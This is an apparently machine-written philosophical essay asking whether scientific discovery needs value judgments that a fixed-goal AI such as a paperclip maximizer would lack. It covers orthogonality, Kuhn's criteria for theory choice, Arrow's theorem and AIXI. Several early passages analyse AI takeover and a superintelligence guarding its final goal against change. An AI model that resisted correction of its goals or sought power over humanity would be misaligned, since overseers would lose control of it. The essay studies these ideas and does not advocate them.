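# Does scientific discovery need evaluative judgment that a fixed-goal AI would lack?

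## The argument from science against fixed-goal AI

Scientific discovery involves judgments of value as well as fact. Scientists decide which of two theories that fit the same data is better, which questions deserve ten years of work, and sometimes that a thing is worth knowing even though it has no known use. These judgments matter to the dispute over whether an artificial intelligence (AI) could become powerful enough to overcome humanity while caring only about some trivial goal its makers happened to give it. If discovery depends on value judgments that such a machine cannot make, the machine could not do the research needed to gain that much power. Critics of this argument think that a capable enough planner has good reason to do science whatever its goal is, and could learn to do it well.

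The dispute rests on a distinction between final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues only because they serve a final goal. *Orthogonality*, a page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), gives the example of a person who takes up carpentry because she needs a table and a neighbour who takes it up because he enjoys the work. A fixed-goal AI is one whose final goal stays the same while its beliefs, methods and instrumental goals may change. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, which *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces to a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Its only final goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. It might study metallurgy for a year, drop it for chemistry and revise its beliefs about both, so long as each change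 served that goal.

The claim that such agents are possible is usually called the orthogonality thesis, a name Bostrom (2012) gave it in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. The name comes from picturing intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles. By intelligence, Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. He allows that a very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and that an agent with an urgent desire to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns only which agents are possible, not how hard they would be to build.

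Bostrom argues that we cannot assume a superintelligence, an intellect far better than ours in virtually every field, would share human values such as scientific curiosity. He does not think that lacking curiosity would hold the machine back. Information and better technology help with almost any final goal, so an agent with no love of knowledge would still seek both as instrumental goals. An agent with an open-ended goal and a chance to become the first superintelligence would place a very high value on improving its own thinking, since this could give it a decisive advantage over everyone else. Proponents of the argument from science dispute the claim that such an agent could do without curiosity.

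### General and instrumental intelligence

The argument grew out of an objection about ethics. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard case for thinking that AI threatens human survival. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. Its second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept each premise on some reading of "intelligence", but they think the two readings differ. The first premise concerns general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, and includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. The second holds for what they call instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal.

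The argument assumes that a superintelligent AI could escape human control and that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, which is the orthogonality thesis. If both premises are about general intelligence, orthogonality becomes doubtful, because people reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revised ones, and a greater intellect should be able to do the same. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the loss of control becomes doubtful. A chess program can play superbly without representing anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to recognize that it could also win by seizing the power supply or removing its opponent. Müller and Cannon describe this as stepping out of a "frame", the range of things that count as relevant to the problem at hand.

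Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with two soldiers. The foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, and his problem, to fight and stay alive, stays much the same. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle shifts, and she may decide to lose one engagement in order to win the war. Müller and Cannon argue that an AI would have to be capable of the general's kind of thinking to threaten the species, and they ask why an AI that can rethink its problem in this way should be unable to rethink its final goal. It seems arbitrary to them that a vastly improved Go-playing system could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent but could not think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

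The example of the general supports their argument less than they suppose. She changes her frame many times during the battle, but always with the same aim of winning the war. A fixed-goal AI would work in just this way. The example shows that thinking flexibly about what is relevant goes well beyond following orders, but it gives no reason to expect that such thinking will change the final goal.

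The mathematician Olle Häggström pressed a similar point in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He finds it hard to name any aspect of intelligence that does not serve some goal, and he proposes treating all intelligence as instrumental until somebody produces a clear counterexample. Both premises can then use the same notion of intelligence, and the dilemma disappears. He does not think ethical reasoning is a counterexample. He says a thought is accessible to an AI in the weak sense if the AI can consider whether it is true, and in the strong sense if the AI can also conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go player could consider the claim that killing all humans has negative utility. If "negative utility" means fewer games won, it would conclude that the claim is false, and being more intelligent would only make it less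 likely to get this wrong.

Häggström also explains why an agent that reflects on its final goal would rarely change it. Suppose something prompts the paperclip maximizer to ask whether preserving ecosystems might be a better goal. Since it has not yet changed its goal, it compares the two by how many paperclips each would produce. Keeping its current goal will usually produce more, so it keeps that goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why such a clever machine could not see that ecosystems matter more and change its goal. Häggström answered that the final goal of a machine that did so would never have been paperclips, but something like making paperclips until a worthier aim turned up.

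Häggström allows that an AI might sometimes change its final goal. A stronger AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless a paperclip maximizer rewrites its goal, and offer 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it agrees. The maximizer would then agree because doing so would lead to more paperclips. Bostrom lists similar cases, such as an agent that adopts promise-keeping as a final goal so that others will trust it. A deeper exception would arise if there were objective moral truths, if any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and if knowing them compelled it to act on them. Häggström doubts that all three conditions hold, but he concedes that his reply to Lindenfors is a bit circular because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

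Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, question whether instrumental reason requires an agent to keep its goal. In their example, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints on the first day, doesn't press the button, and on the second day no longer wants a blue wall. On their view she never acts irrationally, because she never neglects a goal that she has at the time. A critic in the paper's online discussion argues that she makes a mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall blue then and keeping the goal is a necessary means to it.

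Another participant in the discussion used formulas to distinguish two kinds of agent. Let *s<sub>t</sub>* be the state of the world at time *t*, *V<sub>0</sub>* the value that the agent's present goal gives to a state, and *V<sub>t</sub>* the value given by its goal at time *t*. An agent that maximizes E[Σ *V<sub>0</sub>*(*s<sub>t</sub>*)], the expected total over all future times as measured by its present goal, has reason to protect that goal. One that maximizes E[Σ *V<sub>t</sub>*(*s<sub>t</sub>*)] would do best to rewrite its goal into something very easy to satisfy. The critic seems to me right about the first kind of agent, which is the kind that people worried about AI have in mind. Even if Southan, Ward and Semler are right, they show only that an agent may drop its goal without error. They do not claim that it will, and a fixed-goal AI remains possible either way.

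### From ethics to science

Müller and Cannon do not discuss science. The argument from science is a reconstruction that replaces ethical reflection in their dilemma with scientific judgment. This repairs a weakness in the original, because an AI that doesn't reflect on ethics could still plausibly conquer the world, while it is much less plausible that an AI that is bad at science could. Scientific judgment is also a candidate for the counterexample that Häggström asked for, an aspect of intelligence that does not reduce to finding means to a given end.

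1. To overpower humanity, an AI would have to make new scientific discoveries.
2. Making new scientific discoveries requires evaluative judgment, that is, judgment that something is better, more important or more worth doing, as opposed to judgment of what is the case.
3. A fixed-goal AI lacks evaluative judgment.
4. Therefore a fixed-goal AI could not overpower humanity.

The premise that conquest needs new science is open to doubt. Bostrom describes a superintelligence that perfects molecular manufacturing and self-copying space probes, but that superintelligence already has no serious rivals. To reach that position, an AI might need only persuasion, theft and existing weapons. If so, the argument's first premise is false, and the argument fails whatever is true of scientific judgment. The other two premises would still matter, because together they imply that the orthogonality thesis is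 false for any AI intelligent enough to do original research.

The argument from science would be a stronger denial of the orthogonality thesis than most. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguish a weak form of the thesis, on which each pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in some environment, from a strong form, on which each pairing is possible in every environment. Their counterexamples, such as the threat to the paperclip maximizer, depend on the environment, so they count only against the strong form. If discovery requires something that a fixed-goal AI cannot have, no change of environment will supply it, and the weak form is false too.

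Stuart Armstrong's essay *General purpose intelligence* shows how much a person who denies orthogonality has to accept. There must be some goal that no efficient real-world agent could have. A designer with unlimited intelligence and resources would fail to build an agent with that goal, and so would a rich human society that tried for a million years. This is hard to believe of paperclips, since a society devoted to them would presumably set up laboratories and make discoveries. A defender of the argument from science can reply that ordinary scientists would staff those laboratories, and that their curiosity and pride in their work would drive the research. That is a fair reply about the society, but it does not help with Armstrong's other cases, in which the designer is free to build the agent in any way.

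The closest recent support for the second premise is *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* by the systems theorist Francis Heylighen (2026). Heylighen starts from the problem of relevance, which is that any realistic situation allows far more courses of action than a physical computer could score against a single measure of success. Living things cope because evolution gave them many separate values, such as a dislike of bitter tastes, which rule out most options before deliberation begins. He thinks that an AI held to one goal would lose these filters and so become less creative, even at pursuing that goal. He also holds that gathering worthwhile data is "value-driven", guided by intuition, experience and hypotheses.

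An agent cannot calculate exhaustively, so Heylighen is right that it needs filters. But a fixed-goal AI can learn filters and keep those that serve its goal, just as, on Heylighen's own account, an animal's many values all stand in for the single criterion of fitness. His evidence therefore supports the claim that research needs evaluative judgment much better than it supports the claim that a fixed-goal AI would lack it.

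### Kinds of judgment, and what it means to lack one

"Evaluative judgment" covers at least three activities, and the argument from science may hold for one but not another. Suppose a paperclip maximizer is investigating why steel wire breaks.

- **Judging theories.** Two accounts of metal fatigue fit the measurements equally well, and one of them is simpler or explains more besides. To prefer it is to apply an epistemic value, a feature that counts in favour of a theory as knowledge.
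- **Judging problems.** The AI could study wire or turn to some odd behaviour of crystals that may lead nowhere. This is a judgment of pursuit-worthiness, of how far a question deserves work now. People who do it well without an explicit rule have what scientists call taste.
- **Valuing knowledge as an end.** Somebody may want to understand crystals whether or not the understanding ever improves a paperclip. This is curiosity for its own sake.

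The word "lacks" in the third premise is also ambiguous. An AI might be unable to understand a standard such as simplicity. It might understand the standard but be unable to apply it, defining simplicity correctly but choosing badly between two theories, or between two projects competing for the same budget. Or it might understand and apply the standard well but not care about it for its own sake, preferring simpler theories only because they predict better and better predictions help it make more paperclips.

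Either a failure to understand or a failure to apply would stop an AI from doing science. The definition of superintelligence does not settle whether a fixed-goal AI must fail in either way. Häggström can say that a superintelligence can think about anything humans can, but this leaves open whether anything with a fixed goal could become a superintelligence.

Not caring about scientific standards is different from not understanding them. Two researchers who understand the same standards and apply them equally well will accept the same theories and run the same experiments, and a wire they test will break at the same load whatever their reasons for testing it. Armstrong points out that working at gunpoint or for a salary doesn't change a person's abilities. *Orthogonality* argues that the same is true of machines, since whatever reasoning lets one mind make tiny titanium cubes for pay could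 guide another that wants nothing except cubes. It also describes an alien who learns to compute exactly which jokes people will find funny but is never amused by one. Similarly, a mind could rank theories as well as Einstein did and take no pleasure in it.

Science is an easier case than ethics for a fixed-goal AI. For the Go player, "keeping promises is better" is false if "better" means "wins more games". For the paperclip maximizer, "the simpler theory is better" is true whenever simpler theories predict better, so the claim is strongly accessible in Häggström's terms. The maximizer would still reject the claim that useless knowledge is worth having.

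One could object that understanding a standard is not so separate from caring about it. Müller and Cannon mention a tradition in ethics, including Kant, according to which anyone who really knows that an act is right is moved to do it. If scientific standards worked this way, an AI that fully grasped why a theory was good would come to value good theories for their own sake, and its goal would no longer be fixed. But the carpenter who only needs a table can tell a good joint from a bad one, and nothing in scientific practice suggests that a metallurgist who works for the money can't recognize a good theory. Bostrom adds that even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, a strong enough standing desire could override them.

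So the argument from science is open to the objection Müller and Cannon raised about "intelligence", because it can use "lacks" in two senses. The third premise is obviously true if it means that a fixed-goal AI does not care about scientific standards as ends, since that holds by definition. The second premise needs the AI to lack understanding or skill. To connect the two, a defender has to show that not caring about the standards makes an agent worse at understanding or applying them. That looks hard to show for judgments of theories. It is easier to imagine for curiosity, since an AI that studied only what it could see a use for might pass over the odd crystals and miss a discovery whose use nobody could have foreseen. Whether it would pass them over depends on how well it can estimate the value of information, which is the expected gain by its own goal from learning something before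 it acts. The physicist David Deutsch would say the obstacle is instead that such a machine cannot criticize and revise its own aims.

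## Standards for choosing between theories

Measurements alone never settle which theory is right, because more than one theory will fit them. Suppose the paperclip maximizer bends twenty steel wires until they break and plots the number of bends each survived against its thickness. It can draw a smooth curve that passes close to all twenty points, or any number of wild curves that pass exactly through them and give different predictions for a twenty-first wire. Philosophers call this underdetermination. Longino (1996) explains in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* that a theory's content goes beyond what observation can check, so no amount of data picks out a single theory.

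A correct prediction does not support everything in the theory behind it. The philosopher John Norton illustrates this in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, a chapter of *The Material Theory of Induction*, with a hypothesis that joins a claim from astronomy to an unrelated claim from economics. If astronomers confirm the first claim, the hypothesis has made a true prediction, but the economic claim has no more support than before. Evidence for one part of a theory supports another part only if something links them, and scientists look for that link when they ask whether a theory is simple or explains what it predicts.

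### Kuhn's five criteria

The best-known list of such standards comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, who named five in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977). A theory should be accurate, meaning that its consequences agree with existing observations. It should be consistent, both internally and with accepted theories in neighbouring fields. It should have broad scope, reaching well beyond the facts it was meant to explain. It should be simple, bringing order to phenomena that would otherwise look unconnected. And it should be fruitful, leading researchers to new phenomena or to unnoticed relations between known ones.

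Kuhn thought these standards vital to science, but he denied that they dictate a choice. Each is imprecise, and they often conflict. Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the planets circle the earth, and Copernicus's, in which they circle the sun, illustrate both problems. To account for the broad pattern of planetary motion, Copernicus needed one circle per planet and Ptolemy two, so in that sense Copernicus's theory was simpler. But calculating the position of Mars on a given night took about as much work with either theory. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because a stationary earth was part of the physics that explained why stones fall and how water pumps work. By Kuhn's account, Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died.

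Even when two theories differ in accuracy, each may be more accurate than the other about some facts. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances before and after a reaction. The older phlogiston theory had barely addressed these weights, but it could explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do, and the oxygen theory could not. A chemist who cared only about accuracy still had to decide which of these facts mattered more.

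Kuhn concluded that the criteria work as values, which guide a choice without determining it, as a rule would. Two scientists can share all five criteria but weigh them differently, and so back different theories without either being irrational. If he was right, theory choice takes evaluative judgment, as the second premise of the argument from science requires. But a fixed-goal AI could also weigh criteria, though it is unclear where it would get the weights.

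### Whether any rule can combine the criteria

*Theory Choice and Social Choice* (Okasha 2011) treats each criterion for choosing between theories as a voter and each theory as a candidate. Okasha showed that Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting, therefore limits the formulas that can combine separate rankings into an overall one.

| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
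| Accuracy | T1 | T2 | T3 |
| Simplicity | T2 | T3 | T1 |
| Scope | T3 | T1 | T2 |

If one theory counts as better than another when it does better on most criteria, there may be no best theory. For example, when three theories are compared on accuracy, simplicity and scope, T1 may be better than T2 on accuracy and scope, T2 better than T3 on accuracy and simplicity, and T3 better than T1 on simplicity and scope. Each theory is then worse than one of the others.

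In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble extends beyond majority rule. He showed that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking can meet four conditions he set for a reasonable rule. Applied to theories, the first condition is that the rule must work for any combination of rankings. Second, a theory that does better than another on every criterion must rank above it overall. Third, the overall order of two theories must depend only on how each criterion orders those two. Fourth, no single criterion may always determine the overall order.

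The third condition, about pairs, is the least obvious. One scoring rule gives a theory two points for each first place and one for each second. This rule can't produce a circle, and under it all three theories in the table tie on three points. If T3 came last on every criterion, and the order of T1 and T2 stayed the same on each, T1 would earn five points and T2 four. Whether T1 beats T2 or ties with it would therefore depend on where T3 ranks, which seems irrational if all that matters is how T1 and T2 compare.

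Kuhn thought there were many acceptable ways to combine the criteria and no way to single one out, but on Okasha's analysis there may be no acceptable way. An empiricist could give up the fourth condition, letting accuracy overrule everything else and using simplicity only to break ties. But measurements contain errors, and under this rule a wild curve through all twenty of the maximizer's points would beat the smooth curve near them. Restricting science to choices between two theories avoids Arrow's result, but scientists often compare more than two. Climate researchers, for instance, compare many models at once.

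The philosopher Michael Morreau thinks that the danger never arises. His *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (2015), a reply to Okasha with the same main title, defends Kuhn by rejecting the condition that a rule must handle any combination of rankings. Voters could have had other preferences, but a theory that is simpler than another could not have been less simple, because a theory with different equations would be a different theory. Only accuracy rankings can vary, since the data might have come out differently. So there is no reason to require a rule to handle every imaginable simplicity ranking.

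Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, largely accepts this point but says that it does not remove the threat. Mathematicians have proved results like Arrow's for many restricted sets of rankings, and Morreau did not prove that the set relevant to theory choice is an exception. Okasha reports a partial answer from the economist John Weymark. With two criteria, one fixed and one free to vary, and no ties on either, an acceptable rule exists. But among any three theories, one criterion alone will decide between at least one pair. Boyer-Kassem (2026) continues the debate in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*.

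Okasha adapts another solution from the economist Amartya Sen. A ranking records only order, not whether T1 is slightly or vastly more accurate than T2, or whether the gain in accuracy outweighs the loss in simplicity. Sen showed that Arrow's conditions become compatible if a rule can use measurements that allow some comparison between voters, or in this case between criteria. Measuring each criterion more finely is not enough without such comparison. If each scale has a true zero and no negative values, it is enough to compare percentages, as when a theory has 10% less scope than its rival but is 15% more accurate.

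Statisticians already use such rules. The Akaike criterion scores a hypothesis by taking the logarithm of the probability it gives to the observed data and subtracting the number of adjustable constants in its family of curves. A straight line has two constants and a parabola three. If the best line has a log-probability of −20.0 and the best parabola −19.5, their scores are −22.0 and −22.5, so the line scores higher even though it fits less well. If the parabola's log-probability were −18.0, its score would be −21.0, higher than the line's.

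Okasha concedes that such scales are not always available. Nobody knows how to measure how much more fruitful one theory is than another. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga argues that the escape will seldom work. Where it does work, many different formulas satisfy all the conditions, which is close to Kuhn's view that no single formula for choosing theories is the correct one.

A fixed-goal AI has an advantage over a divided scientific community because it can measure every criterion in the same unit. If its goal is to make paperclips, it can compare a more accurate theory with one of broader scope by how many paperclips it expects to gain from relying on each. But to estimate those numbers, it needs some prior view about which theories are likely to predict well. Its goal gives it a reason to have such a view but doesn't determine what the view should be.

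### Simplicity in Solomonoff induction and AIXI

One proposal for that starting point comes from the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, who in the 1960s turned the preference for simple theories into a formula. He treated a theory as a computer program that prints out the data. Before any data arrive, a program ℓ bits long gets the weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so each extra bit halves it. Philosophers and statisticians call such a starting weight a prior. The prior probability of a string of data *x* is the sum over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*:

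M(*x*) = Σ<sub>*p*</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(*p*)</sup>

To predict what comes next, an agent compares the weights of the programs that produce each possible continuation of the data. If a 100-bit program and a 110-bit program both reproduce the data so far, the shorter one gets 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, times as much weight. The agent never has to accept one theory and discard the rest.

This puts accuracy and simplicity on a common scale. A program that gets some measurements wrong must include a list of corrections, which makes it longer. Scope counts too, since a single program that covers wires and springs will usually be shorter than two separate ones. Solomonoff's method is also guaranteed to predict well eventually if some computable process generates the sequence of yes-or-no data. Over an endless sequence, the expected total of its squared prediction errors is at most about 0.35 times the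 length in bits of the shortest description of that process, or about 350 for a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe.

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, combines this prior with a goal. It is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent and not a program that anyone could run. At each step *t* it takes an action *a*, receives an observation *o* and a numerical reward *r*, and plans ahead to a final step *m*. It chooses the action

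*a<sub>t</sub>* = argmax<sub>*a<sub>t</sub>*</sub> Σ<sub>*o<sub>t</sub>r<sub>t</sub>*</sub> … max<sub>*a<sub>m</sub>*</sub> Σ<sub>*o<sub>m</sub>r<sub>m</sub>*</sub> (*r<sub>t</sub>* + … + *r<sub>m</sub>*) Σ<sub>*q*</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup>

The last sum covers every program *q* that, given the agent's actions, would produce that history of observations and rewards. AIXI weights each possible history by the simplicity of the programs that would produce it, multiplies that weight by the total reward still to come, and picks the action with the highest expected total, assuming it also acts well later. In Hutter's version, the reward is a signal from outside the agent. A paperclip maximizer would instead use the number of paperclips in each history.

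That replacement would not change the weights 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup>. An AIXI that wanted stamps would initially find each theory as plausible as one that wanted paperclips would, and given the same actions and observations, the two would rank theories identically. AIXI's preference for simple theories is part of how it forms beliefs, not a final goal or something it adopted to gain reward. The third premise of the argument from science is false of such an agent if "lacks evaluative judgment" means that it has no standard for judging theories.

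The standard is partly arbitrary, because the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. On one machine the two programs above might take 100 and 110 bits. On a second, whose instructions happen to include the longer program's main equation, they might take 112 and 100, and the odds would change from 1,024 to 1 in favour of the first to 4,096 to 1 in favour of the second. For any two suitable machines, the lengths can differ only by a limited amount, which enough data will overcome. Twelve observations, each twice as probable under the first theory as under the second, would bring the second machine's odds back to even. But a perverse choice of machine can make that limit as large as you like, and an unlucky choice can also leave AIXI exploring too little.

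The formula also resolves one of Kuhn's ambiguities, because it measures simplicity by a program's length and ignores its running time. That is close to the sense in which Copernicus's theory was simpler, but far from the sense that mattered to astronomers doing calculations. An agent with limited time has reason to care about both length and running time. No computer can calculate Solomonoff's sum exactly, so a real agent would also need approximation methods, which its designers or its training would have to determine.

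An agent needs a starting standard for choosing between theories before it can learn from data. The same is true of people, since nobody chooses her first sense of what counts as a simple explanation. Discovery therefore needs more than a goal and observations, but it doesn't follow that the missing part must be a love of simple theories.

### Knowledge as an end and as a means

Norton objects to calling these standards "values" because we usually think of values as things we prize for their own sake and are free to choose, so two people can disagree about them without either being wrong. Simplicity in science is a means of getting closer to the truth, and the world determines whether it works. A community that judged theories by reading entrails would fail even if it sincerely valued that method. Where simplicity does help, he thinks, it stands in for facts about the subject. For example,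 in Ptolemy's theory it was a coincidence that the planets seemed to wobble in step. Copernicus explained the shared wobble as an effect of watching the planets from a moving earth.

If Norton is right, an agent that cares only about paperclips can treat the standards of good science as a scientist should, as fallible guides to the truth. His view also counts against Kuhn, because it implies that some ways of weighting those standards are better than others. But it doesn't solve the problem of how to weight them, because scientists are often still trying to find out the relevant facts about their subject.

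In *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning*, the philosopher Florian Boge (2026) distinguishes epistemically final values, which are the ends of science, from epistemically instrumental values, which are means to those ends. Knowledge, truth and understanding are candidates for final values because inquiry can properly stop once it reaches them. Accuracy, simplicity, consistency and scope are instrumental because they make inquiry more likely to reach those ends. Which final value takes priority depends on the research. A search for new phenomena aims at knowledge that they exist, while other projects aim at understanding them.

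Something is epistemically final if it is worth having for more than the further knowledge it brings, which is a different sense of "final" from the one in "final goal". Boge leaves open whether people ultimately want even knowledge and understanding for practical reasons. A paperclip maximizer could therefore consider a project incomplete until it knew why steel wire breaks, and still want that knowledge only to make more paperclips.

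Boge's main examples concern machines whose objectives differ from the aims of the research. AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks, helped win a Nobel prize. But biologists also want to know which forces fold a protein and how it folds so fast. The system's training objective mainly measures how far the predicted atoms lie from their true positions, and nothing in it requires the system to represent the folding mechanism. Boge thinks the designers chose this mismatch knowingly, and he gives three reasons not to worry much about it. AlphaFold2 still added to knowledge of protein structures. Its objective suits one part of the folding problem, predicting structure from sequence. And it may have learned something about the mechanism anyway. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), whom Boge cites, gave the system single sequences together with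 decoy structures. Its confidence closely followed how near each decoy was to the real shape, and they inferred that it had learned something like the energy function that governs folding.

Thais, Trotta and colleagues argue in *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment* (2026) that even a machine whose predictions were always correct would not be doing science, because science aims at understanding, which they take to include knowing what would have happened if things had been different. But a fixed-goal AI whose goal requires changing the world needs that knowledge too. To redesign a steel wire, it must know what would happen if the steel had more carbon or cooled more slowly. Where prediction alone is enough for its goal, it might stop there. Human scientists might find its work unsatisfying, but that would not make it any worse at making wire.

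Boge is more worried about mismatches that researchers do not notice. Particle physicists trained networks called autoencoders to compress and rebuild images of particle jets. They reasoned that if a network rebuilt familiar jets well and an unfamiliar one badly, the failure might be a sign of unknown physics. Early results looked promising, but when Finke and colleagues (2021) swapped the data sets and trained the network on the more complex images, it could not flag the simpler ones as unfamiliar. The training objective had rewarded the network for reproducing bright pixels, and a network that could rebuild complicated images could also rebuild simple ones.

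This is a real danger for any system that learns from a training signal what makes a theory good. Such a system could score well on its measure of scientific success and discover nothing. But a fixed-goal AI could run the same test that exposed the fault, and it would have a reason to, since overlooking a phenomenon might mean it makes fewer paperclips. The autoencoder had no such reason, because its objective covered only the images it was given.

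An inquirer may not need to want truth for its own sake to be doing science. Lusk and Elliott (2024), in *Against global aims for science*, find no convincing argument that science as a whole has an aim that limits what particular projects may aim at, though they don't claim to have proved that it has none. The argument from science doesn't depend much on this question, because an AI that discovered a new alloy would have discovered it whether or not philosophers called its work science.

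### How much evidence is enough

Even an agent that judges theories perfectly has to decide when the evidence is good enough to act on. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgments as part of doing science. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that its probability is high enough, and Rudner held that this decision should depend on "how serious a mistake would be". For example, we would want far more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal contaminant than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

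The losses from the two possible errors can determine exactly how confident the maximizer must be before it acts. Suppose it has to decide whether to switch its factories to a new alloy, and let *p* be the probability that wire made from the alloy will hold. If it switches and the wire cracks, it loses 99 million paperclips. If it keeps the old alloy when the new one would have held, it misses out on 1 million. The expected loss, in millions, is 99(1 − *p*) if it switches and *p* if it doesn't, so switching is better when *p* is above 0.99. If the two losses were reversed, it should switch when *p* is above 0.01.

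This calculation requires a measure of how bad each outcome would be, and a fixed goal supplies one. In a human laboratory people may disagree about how bad an outcome is, since a manufacturer and a patient weigh the risk of a toxic drug differently. Thais and colleagues hold that scientists and the public should settle such trade-offs together, and that prediction machines are ill suited to this kind of deliberation. That is a good reason not to leave decisions that affect the public to a paperclip maximizer. But it concerns who is entitled to decide, and a machine can find out whether an alloy cracks without consulting anyone.

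Richard Jeffrey disputed Rudner's conclusion in 1956, arguing that scientists need not accept hypotheses at all, because they can report probabilities and leave the decision to those who have to act. Rudner had already considered this reply and answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.95 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.95. Isaac Levi took a middle course, holding that scientists do accept hypotheses but can weigh the risk of error against purely scientific benefits such as simplicity and explanatory power. Norton adds that most scientific hypotheses have no grave consequences, and that scientists who weigh lives against errors do so as members of society.

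Jeffrey's picture suits a fixed-goal AI better than people. The AI both does the research and acts on it, so it can use its probabilities directly in its decisions, without a separate step of acceptance. An AI with limited time cannot avoid inductive risk entirely, though, because it has to decide when to stop testing and which readings to discard. Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to this earlier stage. In one of her cases, pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about how much toxic damage was visible. Whoever classifies a borderline slide risks either overstating or understating the damage. Menon and Stegenga (2023), in *Sisyphean science*, suggest that the experts could still agree on a more basic description of such slides. Either way, a fixed goal can determine how bad each mistake would be.

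Menon and Stegenga call a step in reasoning a bifurcation point if people with the same evidence but different values would reach incompatible conclusions there. A paperclip maximizer and a stamp maximizer with the same prior and the same evidence would agree that *p* is 0.95. Because their goals differ, the first might refuse the new alloy and the second adopt it, but they would still agree about the steel.

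### Useful falsehoods

In some cases, an agent that wants paperclips more than truth has no reason to prefer a true theory to a false one that serves its goal equally well, and this does no harm. Engineers design machinery with Newton's mechanics although relativity is more accurate, and Boge notes that a theory can promote understanding despite many falsehoods. Engineers know where Newton's equations fail, and the agent could keep track of the same limits.

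The serious worry is that the agent's wishes would influence its beliefs, as happens with people. In the Soviet Union, Trofim Lysenko rejected Mendel's genetics because he thought the rival theory, that acquired traits are inherited, fitted Soviet principles better. Menon and Stegenga cite the resulting disaster in genetics and agricultural biology as an example of values overriding evidence. The state wanted good harvests, which should have been a reason to find out how wheat actually inherits its traits.

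A goal-driven agent does better if it keeps belief separate from desire, because it will use the same belief in many decisions. Suppose the maximizer thinks the new alloy has a 0.95 chance of holding. Switching its factories requires a probability above 0.99, so it keeps the old alloy, but to be safe it also records that the new alloy cracks. Next month it can buy the ore for the new alloy cheaply. Buying would waste 1 million paperclips if the alloy fails, and not buying would forgo 9 million if it holds, so the maximizer should buy at any probability above 0.1. It would have bought if it had kept its estimate of 0.95. Because it recorded that the alloy cracks, it doesn't buy, and on average it loses about 8.5 million paperclips.

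According to Lusk and Elliott, Douglas makes the same separation. Values may help decide when there is enough evidence, but they must not replace it. Douglas proposes this rule to protect science as a source of reliable knowledge. A paperclip maximizer would have its own reason to follow the rule, and AIXI follows it by design, because its formula has separate factors for rewards and the weights of theories.

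The reply is weaker for agents with limited memory. They may have to store conclusions where an ideal agent would store probabilities, and a stored conclusion depends on someone's choice of how probable a claim must be to be accepted. A false belief can also occasionally benefit an agent, as when someone who can read its mind offers it paperclips for holding one. Neither problem gives the agent a general reason to believe convenient theories of metal fatigue. It is more likely to be ignorant of matters that don't affect its present decisions, because an agent can have excellent standards for judging theories about the odd crystals and never look at the crystals.

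## Choosing which problems to study

Most truths are not worth finding. Brown (2010), in *Genuine Problems and the Significance of Science*, gives the example of the infinitely many truths about where things were in his office from one moment to the next. The paperclip maximizer could spend a century accurately recording how dust settles on the wire in its warehouse and be no better off. Kuhn's criteria are little help here because they are for comparing answers, and the maximizer has to choose among questions.

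Working scientists also face more ideas than they can examine. The physicist Steven Weinberg wrote in 1992 that he received about fifty preprints a week and could not have given them all a fair hearing even if he had dropped everything else. He had to judge that some of them, perhaps most, were not worth pursuing. The second premise of the argument from science, that discovery requires evaluative judgment, is most plausible for decisions like this. It is less clear whether a mind must care about science to make them well.

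### Beauty and passion as guides

In 1908 the mathematician Henri Poincaré responded to Leo Tolstoy, who thought "science for its own sake" absurd. Facts are endless, so scientists have to choose among them, and Tolstoy thought moral need was a better guide than idle curiosity, which might set people counting ladybugs. Poincaré agreed that scientists must choose, but he thought they had a better guide than caprice or immediate usefulness, which was to look for facts that will come up again. He imagined a world with sixty billion chemical elements, evenly spread, instead of the sixty or so then known. Almost every pebble would be made of something new, and nothing learned from one would apply to the next. In our world facts do recur, and the best ones to know belong to a general law, because they let us predict many others.

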